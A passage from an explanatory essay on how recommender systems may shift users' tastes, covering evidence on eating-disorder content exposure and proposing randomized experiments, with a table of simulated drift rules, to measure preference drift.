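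A post can make someone feel worse without making them want more posts like it, so even clear evidence that content influences users does not necessarily show preference amplification. A simulation should therefore track wellbeing and affinity separately. Otherwise, an intervention that makes a user feel better by showing them fewer diet videos might seem to fail because the user still clicks on those videos.

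Meta's existing filters missed 98.5% of the sensitive content in the study because Meta designed them to catch rule violations. A recommender can still learn to show such posts to people who respond to them, since it needs only their reactions, not a harm label. But an intervention like the Facebook trial needs a classifier that can identify what to demote.

Reports from patients have similar limits. *AutoLike* (2025) cites a survey by Pruccoli and colleagues of 78 TikTok users at an Italian eating-disorder centre for children and adolescents. 43% of these patients said they had seen unsolicited content promoting eating disorders as a lifestyle, and 59% said TikTok had lowered their self-esteem. The survey suggests that unwanted exposure is common among patients, but it can't show what their tastes would have been without that exposure. Saffari and Pierri's audit includes self-harm and disordered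 eating among its harm categories, but its accounts had no wellbeing or preferences that could change.

A better study would measure teenagers' body satisfaction and interest in this content, then reduce the content in the feeds of a randomly chosen half. If that group's body satisfaction improved compared with the other half's, that would be evidence of influence. If the group later chose such posts less often from a standard list, that would be evidence of drift.

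### An experiment that would measure drift

The same approach would work for other problematic content. A platform would randomly reduce some users' exposure to it for several weeks, then give everyone the same feed for a while. Both groups would then choose from the same set of clips, half of them borderline, with the option to choose none. The clips would be new to everyone, matched for length and quality, and shown in random order. Since the recommender would not select or rank them, its data on each user could not affect the result.

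Platforms can already do the first part on a large scale. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a Netflix experiment that randomly promoted different categories, such as films or unscripted shows, to eight groups of about one million users for five weeks. The Facebook trial also had enough users for a useful test. If people normally chose a borderline clip 20% of the time, and every user made one choice, comparing two groups of 37,000 could reliably detect a difference of about 0.8 percentage points. If only 40% of users took part, the difference would have to be about 1.3 points to be reliably detected.

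The test should take place more than once, because the result may depend on the delay. In *To Switch or Not To Switch*, Zhu, Huberman and Luon (2011) asked people to choose between pairs of items, then to choose again after seeing other people's preferences. People reversed 14.1% of their choices when they chose again immediately and 22.4% when they did so later. The experiment concerned social influence, but it shows that immediate and delayed tests can give different results.

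Timing can also help distinguish the drift rules. Suppose two groups start with the usual taste of 0.2. One watches 20 fights and the other 20 comedies, and then both watch the same 20 comedies. The table shows how much higher the first group's taste for fights is under the earlier rules and rates. For boredom, it shows the difference in response.

| Rule | Difference straight after exposure | Difference after the shared feed |
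|---|---|---|
| Fixed taste | 0 | 0 |
| Attraction | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| Attraction with anchoring | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Biased assimilation | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Self-reinforcement | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Boredom | −0.26 | −0.03 |

An initial negative difference would suggest boredom, while a lasting positive one would be evidence against strong anchoring. To estimate the drift rate, a researcher could give simulated users the feeds that the real groups saw and adjust the rate until the simulated choices matched the real ones. The fitted rate should then predict the results for a new group with a different amount of exposure.

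The result also depends on what replaces the problematic clips. If the treatment group gets comedy instead of fights, a difference in the final test could mean that fights increased the control group's taste for violence or that comedy reduced the treatment group's. Randomly assigning several kinds of replacement, including a varied mix, would help separate these effects.

Researchers would also need to follow people who leave. In Kalra's experiment, the users most affected by the random feed moved to other apps. If the heaviest viewers of problematic content drop out, the remaining treatment group will seem to have become less interested in that content. If those who leave watch the same content elsewhere, their exposure has fallen less than it appears from the platform's logs. Inviting everyone to take the final test outside the app, and asking what else they watched, would reduce both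 problems.

Reducing exposure is ethically safer than increasing it, but it may not reveal how a taste began. Someone who has watched violent clips for years may keep liking them after they become rare, even if the recommender created that taste. The experiment should therefore include new users and randomly give some of them less problematic content from their first day. Their later choices could show whether early exposure creates a taste, while long-standing users' choices could show whether less exposure reduces one.
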